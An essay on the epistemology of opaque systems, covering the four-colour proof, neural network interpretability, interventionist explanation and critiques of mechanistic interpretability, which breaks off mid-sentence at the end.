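# Can a System Too Complex to Survey Be Understood Through Its Relevant Features?

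## What it means for a system to be too complex to survey

Some systems have far more parts than anyone could follow, including large computer simulations, certain mathematical proofs and the artificial neural networks behind current chatbots. People build these systems and can often look at any part, yet nobody can trace how all the parts together produce a given result. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about what anyone can know or understand in such cases. One view is that a person can still understand the system by finding the few features that make a difference to what it does and learning how they do so. On this view, that person can ignore the remaining detail and also predict what the system will do.

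To survey a system is to follow every step or part of it closely enough to see how the whole produces its behaviour. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that fix how strongly one part of the network affects another. The largest networks have trillions of weights, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024). Someone who read a trillion weights at one per second, without sleeping, would finish in about 31,700 years. Even then, they would not have surveyed the network, because a single weight means very little until one knows what the others do.

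### Opacity

Philosophers usually call this condition opacity. Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition in 2009, writing about computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

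Opacity is always relative to someone. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, suggests that when people call a simulation opaque without saying to whom, they mean opaque to a human being of roughly average ability. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity also comes in degrees. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds the requirement that the person responsible for a decision be able to follow the steps in time to make it.

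Humphreys's definition depends heavily on the word "relevant", and Beisbart finds a dilemma there. If we divide a climate simulation into large pieces, such as the state of the model at each time, the pieces clearly matter, but there are few enough of them for a scientist to know. If we divide it into single additions and multiplications, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart counts this against the definition, but it also supports the idea that a system can be understood through its relevant features. If most of the small steps are irrelevant, a scientist may not need to know them to understand the system. Humphreys himself allowed that leaving out detail can increase understanding.

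### A proof that nobody can check by hand

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Appel and Haken, mathematicians at the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976 with the help of computers.

Appel and Haken's strategy was to suppose that some map needs five colours and consider the smallest such map. They drew up a list of 1,482 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that it can't contain any of them, because if it did, an even smaller map would also need five colours. So there is no smallest map that needs five colours, and therefore no map needs five.

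A patient mathematician could check by hand, in a couple of months, that the list has no gaps. Checking that every arrangement on it is impossible is much harder, and the journal's referees tested this part by running their own program. The whole project used 1,200 hours of computer time. The proof filled 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche, according to the two mathematicians' later account, cited in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable in 1979, meaning that mathematicians could not definitively check it by hand.

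Better records did not change this. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, describes a version from 2005 that makes every logical step explicit, so that a computer can check all of it. It rests on a later and leaner list of 633 arrangements, and each of the largest ones still requires about 20,000,000 cases. Anyone can call up any case. Nobody has followed them all, and nobody is going to. (The record has since gone much further: *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* mentions a 2016 proof of another theorem that fills almost 200 terabytes, which a program has verified and no one has read.)

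Mathematicians probably have only a partial understanding of why four colours suffice. They understand the proof's strategy very well, but they can't say why all the arrangements turn out to be impossible, beyond the fact that each one does. Thurston, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought that the controversy over the proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. People knew that the theorem was true and wanted to understand it as well. According to *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026), mathematicians are still looking for a proof that explains why the theorem holds. Appel and Haken allowed that there may be no such proof.

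Having the patience to check every computation would not be enough to find that reason. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan may know that a variable exceeded 1 at one step, and know all the values at the step before, but not understand which of those values was responsible. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently.

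The four-colour proof is an easy case in one respect. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that the two mathematicians knew exactly what their program was doing and could in principle have said at any moment which map it was checking and how far it had got. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned to tell which maps need only four colours and has never made a mistake. Its owner could say which map it was processing and print out every weight, but could not say how it classified the map, because nobody wrote the procedure and there is no plan to compare the steps with.

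### What makes a network opaque, and to whom

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the sum through a simple function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice of *f* returns zero when the sum is negative and otherwise returns the sum unchanged. The result, *a*, is the neuron's activation. Neurons come in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layer takes in the data, such as the pixels of an image, and the last gives the output. A "deep" network has many layers. The weights start out random. A training program then runs through batches of examples and adjusts the weights a little after each batch to reduce the error.

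The program that trains a neural network is well understood, and students in a first course often write one themselves. The network it produces is harder to understand. Beisbart and Räz (2022) write in *Philosophy of science at sea* that scientists who know every parameter of a network (its weights and constants) may still not understand how it works, because so many neurons interact that their activity is hard to match with anything people recognise in the data.

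Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of these networks are enough to make them opaque. The standard is what human experts can say when they inspect a model. If they cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does, the model is inference-opaque. If they cannot say how the training data led to its parameters, it is training-opaque. There are five suspects:

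- size;
- continuity, meaning that the network works with smoothly varying quantities;
- nonlinearity, meaning that outputs do not simply rise in proportion to inputs;
- instrumentality, meaning that the internal variables have no assigned meaning;
- incrementality, meaning that training proceeds batch by batch in some particular order.

Søgaard tests each one by adding it to a model that everybody finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a set of nested if-then rules), and seeing whether the model becomes opaque.

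Only size makes a system inference-opaque. A rule about people taller than six feet and older than fifteen uses continuous quantities and is easy to follow. People cope with tax brackets, which are nonlinear, and scientists constantly make up variables out of other variables. But no one could follow a decision tree with a million nested conditions, even though each condition is plain. Size has the same effect on a program that judges film reviews by counting favourable and unfavourable words. In a short review, four favourable words outweigh two unfavourable ones and the verdict makes sense. As the review gets longer, there are soon more relevant words than a person can hold in mind.

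Training-opacity comes from a network's training history rather than its size. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if thousands of examples have each adjusted those parameters in an order that nobody recorded.

Søgaard conjectures that no small model is inference-opaque, but admits there is no proof that size is the only cause. An obvious objection is that the five properties may cause opacity in combination. Søgaard replies that other kinds of model combine several of them and are still transparent when small. This is decent evidence about small models, but weaker evidence about how the properties combine in a very large one, where size alone already hides the effects of the others.

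The standard concerns what experts can say "upon inspection", and leaves open what they might find out by experiment. If size is the only problem, a smaller description should solve it, but Søgaard points out that the more a summary leaves out, the less faithful it tends to be. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the system does inside, and not only its outputs. Shrinking the network itself doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers can sometimes remove nineteen out of twenty parameters with little loss of performance, but a network of a million would still have 50,000.

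### Features and their relevance

A more promising approach is to look for larger units that explain the system's behavior. A feature is a property that a system's internal state can carry and that may affect what the system does. In a neural network, the simplest candidate is the activation of a single neuron. Another is a direction, which is a fixed mixture of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, which form the vector (3, 4). If the direction is 0.6 of the first neuron plus 0.8 of the second, the amount of that feature present is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same. Directions interest researchers partly because a network may hold more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, an idea called the superposition hypothesis. Many researchers look for these overlapping directions by training a second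 network, called a sparse autoencoder.

To find out what a feature does, a researcher can intervene on it by setting it to a chosen value, then run the later layers and compare the new output with the original. A feature is causally relevant to a behaviour if some intervention on it changes the behaviour. It is semantically relevant if it stands for something, so that its content helps make sense of the behaviour.

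A feature can be causally relevant without being semantically relevant. Suppose a network labels film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. One direction is strong whenever a review contains a negation such as "not good", and turning it down makes the network mislabel those reviews. This direction is causally relevant, and we can see why because it represents negation. Turning down another direction might change just as many labels, even though nobody can say what that direction represents. A third might track the length of the review but have no effect on the label.

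An explanation shows why something happened by identifying what it depended on. Understanding is something a person has, and it takes more than hearing the explanation. Beisbart, following the philosopher Alison Hills, treats it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands an outcome can put the explanation in their own words and can also work out what would have followed if things had been slightly different, which is much harder. Prediction is saying correctly what a system will do in a case not yet observed. A sailor with a good tide table can predict high water without knowing how the moon affects the tides.

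Understanding a network is also different from using it to understand the world, and the view about relevant features concerns the network itself. Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model whose workings they do not know, much as a climate scientist need not know which of two procedures a program uses to compute factorials. She thinks their understanding is limited instead by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing they are studying. Beisbart and Räz describe the opposing view that a network may identify cancerous tumours yet teach people little about tumours while the network itself is poorly understood. The factorial comparison does look strained, because a factorial is easy to define, whereas nobody can say in general what function a trained network computes. A network that relies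 on an accidental pattern in its data can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons.

### Three claims in one

Stated in full, the view makes three claims:

1. Understanding a system does not require surveying it.
2. Understanding comes from finding the system's relevant features and learning what effects they have.
3. Whoever understands a system in this way can predict its behaviour.

The claim about surveys is the easiest to accept. Appel and Haken understood their program without following its run. For a network, where nobody has the plan in advance, the claim requires that the details left out be conditionally irrelevant, meaning that varying them makes no difference to the behaviour once the higher-level features are fixed.

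The claim about features goes further, and could be false even if understanding doesn't require a survey. The behaviour might depend a little on every part of the system, leaving no small set of features to find. Two research teams might find different sets that work equally well, with nothing to show which one the network actually uses. Or the features that drive the behaviour might mean nothing to anyone, in which case they would be causally relevant but not semantically relevant. The claim about features also depends on the claim about surveys, because if understanding did require a survey, no set of features could make a system this size understandable.

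Prediction could fail even if the other two claims hold. A researcher might know the main features and their effects in every case studied so far, but still be wrong about the next input because it activates a feature nobody had found. Correct predictions also wouldn't prove that anyone had found the right features, since the sailor's tide table predicts correctly without identifying what causes the tides.

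## The case that the relevant features are enough

The case for understanding systems through their features starts from a view about what explanations are for. If a kettle won't boil because its fuse has blown, "the fuse has blown" is a good explanation, because a new fuse would make the kettle work. It leaves out the copper atoms in the wires, and nobody thinks it is worse for that. Defenders of the view hold that much larger systems can be like the kettle. Their argument has three premises:

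1. To explain a behaviour is to show what it depends on, meaning which changes to the system would change the behaviour.
2. In some systems a few features carry all of this dependence, or nearly all of it, and the remaining detail is conditionally irrelevant.
3. A person who knows those features, knows how they work together and can reason with them understands the behaviour.

If all three are true of a system, a person can understand it without surveying it. Philosophers can say what premise 2 requires, but only research on particular systems can show which ones meet it.

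### What a behaviour depends on

The first premise comes from interventionism, an account of causation and explanation. The philosopher James Woodward, in *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), says roughly that *X* causes *Y* in circumstances *B* if and only if some intervention that changes the value of *X* in *B* would change the value of *Y*.

This condition is easy to meet because a single change that matters in a single situation is enough. In a large neural network, a huge number of weights would probably meet it, since a big enough change to almost any weight will alter the output for some input. So causal relevance alone can't pick out a few features, and interventionists need a further standard for choosing among true causal claims. They judge an explanation by how well it helps someone answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?"

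The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. Both "the target was scarlet" and "the target was red" give a cause of the pecking, since the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. But only someone told that the target was red could predict that the pigeon would also have pecked at a maroon target.

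The standard of proportionality favours "red". In Woodward's current version, when several explanations of the same behaviour all meet the causal condition, we should prefer the one that most fully shows the pattern of dependence, other things being equal. An explanation can fall short by including a dependence that does not exist or by omitting one that does. The "scarlet" explanation omits one, so it is true but less informative.

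Proportionality lets us use a short description when it loses nothing relevant to the behaviour we want to explain. It does not always favour the broader description, since a chart that listed every shade and marked the ones the pigeon pecks at would be just as good as "red", though longer. If the pigeon pecked harder at brighter reds, "red" would still explain why it pecked but not how hard.

Woodward applies these standards only to explanations that someone has produced, or "exhibited". In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said he did not understand why some materials superconduct, or carry current without resistance, when they are cold enough. He had helped create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that governs electrons, and knew that it covered the electrons in a superconductor. Superconductivity presumably followed from the theory, so in one sense an explanation already existed.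 But nobody had shown how it followed, or what it depended on, until John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did.

Knowing that an explanation exists is therefore a much smaller achievement than having one, just as knowing that a theorem has a proof is a smaller achievement than proving it. A neural network's behaviour follows from its weights and input, but anyone who says only this is in Feynman's position of knowing that an explanation exists without having it.

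A complete printout of the network's calculations on one input is a harder case. It leads step by step from the input to the output, and Woodward allows that someone can exhibit a derivation that no human can follow. The computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem is one such derivation. An exhibited explanation is therefore not enough for understanding, which is why the argument needs its third premise.

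### When detail stops mattering

The second premise depends on conditional irrelevance. Let *E* be the behaviour, *X* a small set of features and *Y* the much larger set of details. According to Woodward, the details are irrelevant to *E*, conditional on the features, when:

- interventions on the features can change *E*;
- interventions on the details can change *E*;
- once we fix the features at any values, no intervention on the details that keeps the features at those values changes *E*.

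In many systems the details settle what the features are, as the positions of individual people settle how many are in a room. The last condition then has a simple form. For any two complete states of the system, *y* and *y*′:

if *X*(*y*) = *X*(*y*′), then *E*(*y*) = *E*(*y*′).

The relevant features are enough if two states with the same features always produce the same behaviour. This condition is demanding because it covers every detailed state, so a few examples of different states that share features and behave alike would not establish it.

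The temperature, pressure and volume of a gas are very nearly enough to understand the behaviour that thermodynamics describes. Once we fix them, the positions and speeds of the gas's molecules make no further difference to that behaviour, except in a vanishingly small set of cases. But these three features are nearly enough only for that behaviour, and physicists need quantum mechanics to explain how much heat a gas must absorb to become one degree warmer.

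In other systems the condition might fail badly. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff called this "model chaos", and pointed out that if it were the rule, anyone modelling a bulldozer would have to model its quarks. Woodward accepts that such a system may be impossible to explain.

Woodward claims only that an explanation in terms of features would be no worse, though not necessarily better, for the behaviour in question than a complete explanation in terms of details, if anyone could produce one. This is enough for the argument, because if the details are conditionally irrelevant, a person who surveyed the entire system would be no better at saying when the behaviour occurs than a person who knew only the features.

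An imaginary machine has 1,000 switches, each either up or down, and rings a bell whenever at least 600 are up. The switches have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, a number with 302 digits. Predicting the bell doesn't require surveying them, because it depends on only one feature, the number of switches that are up.

The count *N* is causally relevant, since raising it from 599 to 600 makes the bell ring. Each switch is causally relevant too, because when exactly 599 of the others are up, its position determines whether the bell rings. But once the count is fixed, it makes no difference which switches are up. There are roughly 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to have exactly 600 up, and the bell rings in every one. So a count with 1,001 possible values can replace all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements without losing any information about when the bell rings.

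Suppose an electrician rewires switch 1 as an override, so that the bell rings whenever switch 1 is up. With 300 switches up, the bell rings if switch 1 is among them and stays silent if it isn't. Two arrangements with the same count can now produce different behaviour, so the details are no longer conditionally irrelevant. The count is still enough when it is zero, since switch 1 must be down, and when it is 600 or more, since the bell rings anyway. For counts from 1 to 599, we also need to know whether switch 1 is up.

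This is easy to repair. Let *M* be the number of other switches that are up. The bell rings if and only if switch 1 is up or *M* ≥ 600. *M* has 1,000 possible values and switch 1 has two positions, so we now have 2,000 combinations to consider instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The repaired description mixes a broad feature with one small detail. Woodward thinks that good explanations of human behaviour probably do the same, because some facts about the brain still matter once we hold all the psychological ones fixed.

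How often overlooking the override leads to a mistake depends on how people use the machine. If they set every switch by tossing a coin, the count almost never reaches 600 and switch 1 is up half the time, so someone who knew only about the count would be wrong about half the time. If switch 1 is up on one day in a thousand, the same person would be right on at least 999 days out of a thousand.

Real systems rarely meet the condition perfectly, and Woodward allows weaker versions of it. The details might be irrelevant in almost all cases, or only within the range of conditions that usually occur. These versions are much easier to satisfy, but a system can satisfy them and still have an override that nobody has discovered.

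Experimenters can search for an override by holding the count fixed and shuffling the switches. With 300 up, switch 1 is up in three shuffles out of ten, so ten shuffles would miss an override on that switch only about 3% of the time. But if the override works only when twenty particular switches are all up, fewer than one shuffle in twenty billion would set it off. An explanation based on the count would then pass any practical test of this kind and still be incomplete.

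### How the features fit together

A list of the relevant features does not explain even the rewired machine. The electrician could have wired switch 1 the other way, so that the bell *never* rings while that switch is up. The relevant features would still be switch 1 and the count of the others, but the machine would behave differently. To explain either version, we have to say how the two features combine.

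Philosophers who study mechanisms in biology have long argued that a complex system can be understood through its relevant features. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson described two strategies that scientists use, decomposition, which means dividing what the system does into smaller jobs, and localisation, which means working out which part does each job. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study neural networks in the same way and then try recomposition, which means rebuilding the system from the parts they think they have found. The aim is to describe a network's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour.

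Their example of what organisation adds is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with the text that accompanied them on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with "phone" written on it to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the important parts of a picture would have pointed to the label but wouldn't have explained why CLIP used the label and not the fruit. Researchers who looked inside the network found neurons that respond to both images and written words. Knowing this, they could explain the mistake and expect others like it.

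Chris Olah and colleagues provide a more detailed case in their study of an image classifier, InceptionV1. They found neurons that respond to curves and traced the connections back towards the input. Neurons near the input detect simple edges, later neurons combine these into lines and rough curves, and even later ones combine those into clean curves. This circuit spans five layers and more than 50,000 parameters, yet its description takes only a few sentences.

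The researchers tested that description in several ways. To check that the neurons were not just detecting certain curved objects, they showed the neurons artificial curves and found that the curves' colour and filling did not affect their response. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the description, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is unusually good evidence, because nobody could have chosen the weights from a list of features alone. But it concerns only one small part of one network.

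Kästner and Crook argue that even much larger networks, such as GPT-3 with its 175 billion parameters, are not hopelessly complex, because the same patterns recur and nobody needs to examine the parameters one by one. InceptionV1, for instance, has many curve detectors that differ only in the angle of the curve. They also address the worry that networks may not divide into parts with separate jobs. They reply that systems divide more or less well, that the parts need not be single neurons, and that only research can show how well a given network divides. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it leaves open whether premise 2 is true of any particular network.

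### From explanation to understanding

A correct and well-organised explanation doesn't help someone who can't use it. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (De Regt and Dieks, 2003) therefore ties understanding to intelligibility. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of de Regt's later book, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

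The switch machine's original rule is that the bell rings when at least 600 switches are up. Someone who knows this can see immediately that raising another switch will never silence the bell. A complete table of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements would contain the same information, but it wouldn't be intelligible in this way, because a reader would have to search it to learn the same thing.

Scientists with different skills find different theories intelligible, and de Regt and Dieks hold that what counts as intelligible can change over time. So a description of a network's features might give understanding only to the researchers who found them, or might become intelligible only after people have worked with it for some years.

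Intelligibility alone is also not enough for understanding. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that a just-so story, made up to fit the facts, might be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the evidence. De Regt even accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it. Premise 1 rules this out, because lengthening the shadow by moving the light doesn't change the flagpole's height. A defender of the view should therefore require both an explanation that correctly shows what the behaviour depends on and a person who can reason with it.

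A short explanation of a complex system will usually be false in places, so it may seem doubtful that it can help anyone understand the system. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) takes up this problem for LIME, a method for explaining individual decisions made by a complicated model. To explain why a bank's model turned down a loan, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which facts about the applicant mattered most.

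Critics call this a rationalisation, because the formula works quite differently from the model and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that respectable scientific models have the same two faults. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its temperature and amount. Physicists derive it by treating the molecules as if they did not interact, although they do, and its predictions are only roughly right. Students who learn the law still come to understand something about gases.

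Fleisher gives several reasons why such falsehoods can help. The simplest is that they keep a model small enough for people to grasp. Another comes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that explanations should cite only what makes a difference to the outcome. On this account, physicists make no mistake when they set the interactions between molecules to zero, because doing so signals to anyone competent that the interactions make no important difference for this purpose.

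Some useful models also leave out things that do make a difference. Vampire bats that have fed will share blood with bats that have not, which seems hard to explain by natural selection. Biologists explain it with a repeated two-player game in which returning favours benefits a player in the long run. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, and both facts affect how traits spread. By ignoring them, biologists can isolate the one pattern they care about, the benefit of returning favours.

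The gas law supports the argument better than the bat model does, because the details it leaves out are close to conditionally irrelevant, as premise 2 requires. The bat model doesn't fit premise 2, since it leaves out details that matter, but biologists still learn something from it. If Fleisher is right, people can gain some understanding even of systems that fail premise 2, but only of one pattern in the system's behaviour.

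LIME has had useful successes, such as showing that a classifier that could tell wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the pictures. But physicists know roughly when the gas law breaks down, while users of LIME often don't know when its simplified models do. Fleisher acknowledges that different methods of this type can disagree about which features mattered most to the same decision. So the comparison with science shows that a simplified model can give genuine understanding, but we need further evidence to tell whether a particular one does.

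### Which features to choose

The argument so far assumes that some features are better to cite than others. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionists have no way to say which ones are better. Interventionists count anything with at least two possible values as a variable, so anyone can invent strange variables that satisfy their standards.

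Franklin-Hall was responding to an earlier definition of proportionality, which required a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. A variable with just two values, *scarlet* and *cyan*, meets this requirement, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan. The definition therefore gives no reason to prefer a variable with the values *red* and *not red*.

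An interventionist could add that the values must cover all the ways the behaviour might come about. But then the standard goes too far in the other direction. Suppose the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain with a current. Then the best explanation would be that it saw a red target *or* got food *or* felt a tickle *or* received a current. Similarly, if rabbits became scarce in some area because foxes multiplied, the best explanation would be that foxes multiplied, or there was a flood, or hunters came, or an earthquake buried the warrens. Scientists don't give explanations like these because they give so little information about what happened.

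Requiring causal relationships to hold under a wide range of conditions doesn't help either. We can write the conditions into the variable, so that it becomes "a red target in good light, or a tickle with nothing in the way", and so on for every possible case. The relationship then always holds, but the explanation is little more than that the pigeon pecked because it was in a situation that makes it peck. Franklin-Hall compares this to Molière's doctor, who says opium makes people sleepy because it has the power to cause sleep.

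Conditional irrelevance can be satisfied trivially in the same way. For any system, we can define a feature that is present in exactly those states that lead to the behaviour. Two states that agree on this feature always behave alike, so the remaining details are conditionally irrelevant, but we have learned nothing about how the system works. Conditional irrelevance can therefore show that a set of features is complete, but not that the features are worth knowing.

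Franklin-Hall considers two ways to limit the choice of variables. The first is to allow only properties that are "natural", in a sense that philosophers such as David Lewis have tried to define. But if we identify natural properties by looking at the ones scientists use, the limit explains very little. The second, from John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can currently manipulate. The right explanation would then change whenever someone invented a new tool, which seems to make it depend too much on us.

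Woodward replies that the long "or" explanation combines things that an experimenter can change separately. Two variables are distinct if any value of one can occur with any value of the other, as with the colour of the target and the presence of tickling. These two also affect the pigeon by different routes, so a blindfold would stop the red target from working but not the tickling. Someone who has merged them into one variable can't work this out. The merged version leaves out part of the pattern of dependence, so it does worse by the current definition of proportionality. So does the scarlet-or-cyan variable, which gives no information about any other colour.

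Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, offers a compatible reply about single events. Interventionists explain an event in order to identify interventions that would have changed it. Suppose the pigeon saw a red target and nobody fed or tickled it. From the explanation "It saw a red target", we can learn that only changing the colour would have prevented the pecking. Adding "or was fed or tickled" leaves open whether the cause was tickling, and wrongly suggests that preventing a tickle might have made a difference.

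On Blanchard's account, we lose nothing of this kind by saying "red" instead of "scarlet". A target can have only one of these colours at a time, so making it cyan also stops it from being any shade of red. The account therefore implies that we should merge possibilities that exclude one another and keep factors separate when they can occur together.

The machine with the override shows why this is sensible. Suppose the bell is ringing with switch 1 and 300 others up. An engineer who knew only that switch 1 or at least 600 of the others were up couldn't tell that lowering switch 1 would silence the bell and that lowering the others would not.

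The count also merges things an experimenter can change separately, namely a thousand switches, so a strict ban on merging would rule it out along with the long "or" explanation. Woodward offers no general account of when merging is acceptable. But anyone who knows the count in the original machine can work out what lowering any raised switch would do, because each one reduces the count by exactly one, whereas nobody can work out from "red or fed or tickled" what removing the red target would do. So merging seems harmless when people can still work out the effect of changing each part.

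In the pigeon and machine examples, we know from the start which factors we can change separately, because colour and tickling are familiar and the electrician has the wiring diagram. Researchers who study a trained network have no such list, and may be able to divide the same activations into features in many different ways. The replies to Franklin-Hall would help them compare the candidates they have, but not find better ones.

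## The objection that complex behaviour has no short explanation

The argument for relevant features depends on its second premise, that a behaviour depends almost entirely on a few features. Critics reply that in complex systems, the details a short description omits are often the ones that matter. They are certainly right about some possible systems, and a neural network can be one of them.

### A table with no pattern in it

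A machine that takes in 20 bits and answers yes or no has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs, so a complete table of its behaviour has that many entries. If a coin toss decided each entry, someone who had memorised half the table would still have only an even chance of guessing any given entry in the other half.

Almost every yes-or-no function of 20 bits has no description much shorter than its full table of outputs. The table has about a million one-bit entries, and the number of ways to fill it in has 315,653 digits. Any description of a table can be written as a string of bits, and there are far fewer short strings than tables. Fewer than one table in a thousand has a description that saves even eleven bits.

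A network can compute any of these functions using one neuron for each input that should get a yes. The neuron has a weight of +1 for every bit that is 1 in that input and −1 for every bit that is 0, and its constant is 1 − *k*, where *k* is the number of 1s. If negative sums are set to zero, the neuron outputs 1 for its own input and 0 for all the others, so adding up the neurons' outputs always gives the right answer. A coin-toss table needs about half a million of these neurons, and removing any one makes the network wrong about exactly one input. So nothing in the mathematics of neural networks guarantees that a few features will be enough.

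A parity machine outputs yes when the number of 1s in its input is odd. Its table is just as long, and if the bits are random, knowing 19 of the 20 still leaves yes and no equally likely. But the rule takes one line, and anyone can apply it by reading the bits in order and tracking whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even. A behaviour can therefore depend equally on every part of a system and still have a short explanation. Showing that a great many of a network's neurons matter isn't enough to show that its behaviour has no short explanation.

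### How much a network has to store

Trained networks differ from coin-toss tables because the data they learn from has patterns, but there may be too many patterns for a short explanation to capture. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay criticising the attempt to work out what a network's internal parts do and how they combine. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. They argue that if so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job.

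A summary might also be right about ordinary inputs and wrong about rare ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott think that much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule gets right, and that these are often the dangerous ones. This is the problem of the hidden override switch on a much larger scale. They cite a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, that group accounted for less of the model's performance.

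Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, ask how far anyone can compress what a network has learned. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, which has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games to consider if each of 800 moves allows 100 reasonable choices. Go players have rules of thumb, but any small set of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better, and a network that plays well has to reflect that information.

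Much ordinary knowledge is also hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so people have to learn them one at a time. People can recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object, and know a good deal about each. As of 2019, engineers trying to shrink networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, could not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could read even these smaller networks as explanations.

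Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison with a gas. A few variables can describe a gas because its molecules are alike and their histories soon stop mattering, whereas each cell in a brain may be different, and the effects of its history may last for the animal's whole life. They conclude that, at least for now, people understand the short program that trains a network far better than the network itself.

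This is a strong argument against a short description of everything a large network does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of *how* the network does it. Nobody can shorten the contents of the coin-toss network, but the way it works is simple. Each neuron responds to one input, and the network outputs yes if any neuron is active. Someone who knows this can find the one neuron that matters for a given input and ignore the other half a million. Similarly, what a network has stored about balloons might be impossible to compress even if its way of looking things up is simple. Real networks may not be so orderly, since their facts may overlap and interfere with one another.

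A short explanation also doesn't mean that a smaller model would be enough. "The same curve detector at many different angles" describes thousands of weights in a few words, but a network needs all of those weights to detect the curves.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that networks can be summarised. They recommend studying patterns of activity spread across many neurons, and point out that models often behave much as before when whole layers are removed. They also write that analysing a complex system at a higher level is often enough to understand or predict it. Patterns across many neurons are features too, so they object mainly to features that are too small and to the hope of a complete reconstruction.

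### Simple rules without shortcuts

Even a short description of a system may not help much in predicting its behaviour. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to working out what it will do. To find its state after a million steps, we have to run it for a million steps or do an equivalent amount of work.

Wolfram's best-known examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black or white cells. At every step, a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. One of them, Rule 110, is short enough to memorise in a minute, yet with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. No general method can predict its outcome without working through the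 steps.

Rule 110 is a short rule whose results can take a long time to work out, unlike the coin-toss table, which is huge but gives each answer quickly. According to *Prediction* (2010), a dynamical system chosen at random from all the possible ones is computationally irreducible with probability 1. Similarly, a table chosen at random almost certainly has no short description. But people don't choose the systems they build or study at random, so we can't infer much about those systems from either result.

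Wolfram connects the idea to neural networks in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He argues that training uses complexity already present among possible programs rather than building a carefully engineered structure, so some of its successes may resist explanation. But many networks pass each input through a fixed number of layers and then stop, so processing a single input never reaches a millionth step.

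The idea applies better to an AI system that acts repeatedly in a changing environment. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict such a system will generally be to run it in that exact environment. The essay allows that a coarser model might make reliable but limited predictions.

Training a network also takes many steps, each depending on the last. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, compare it to complex systems in nature and find three properties in common:

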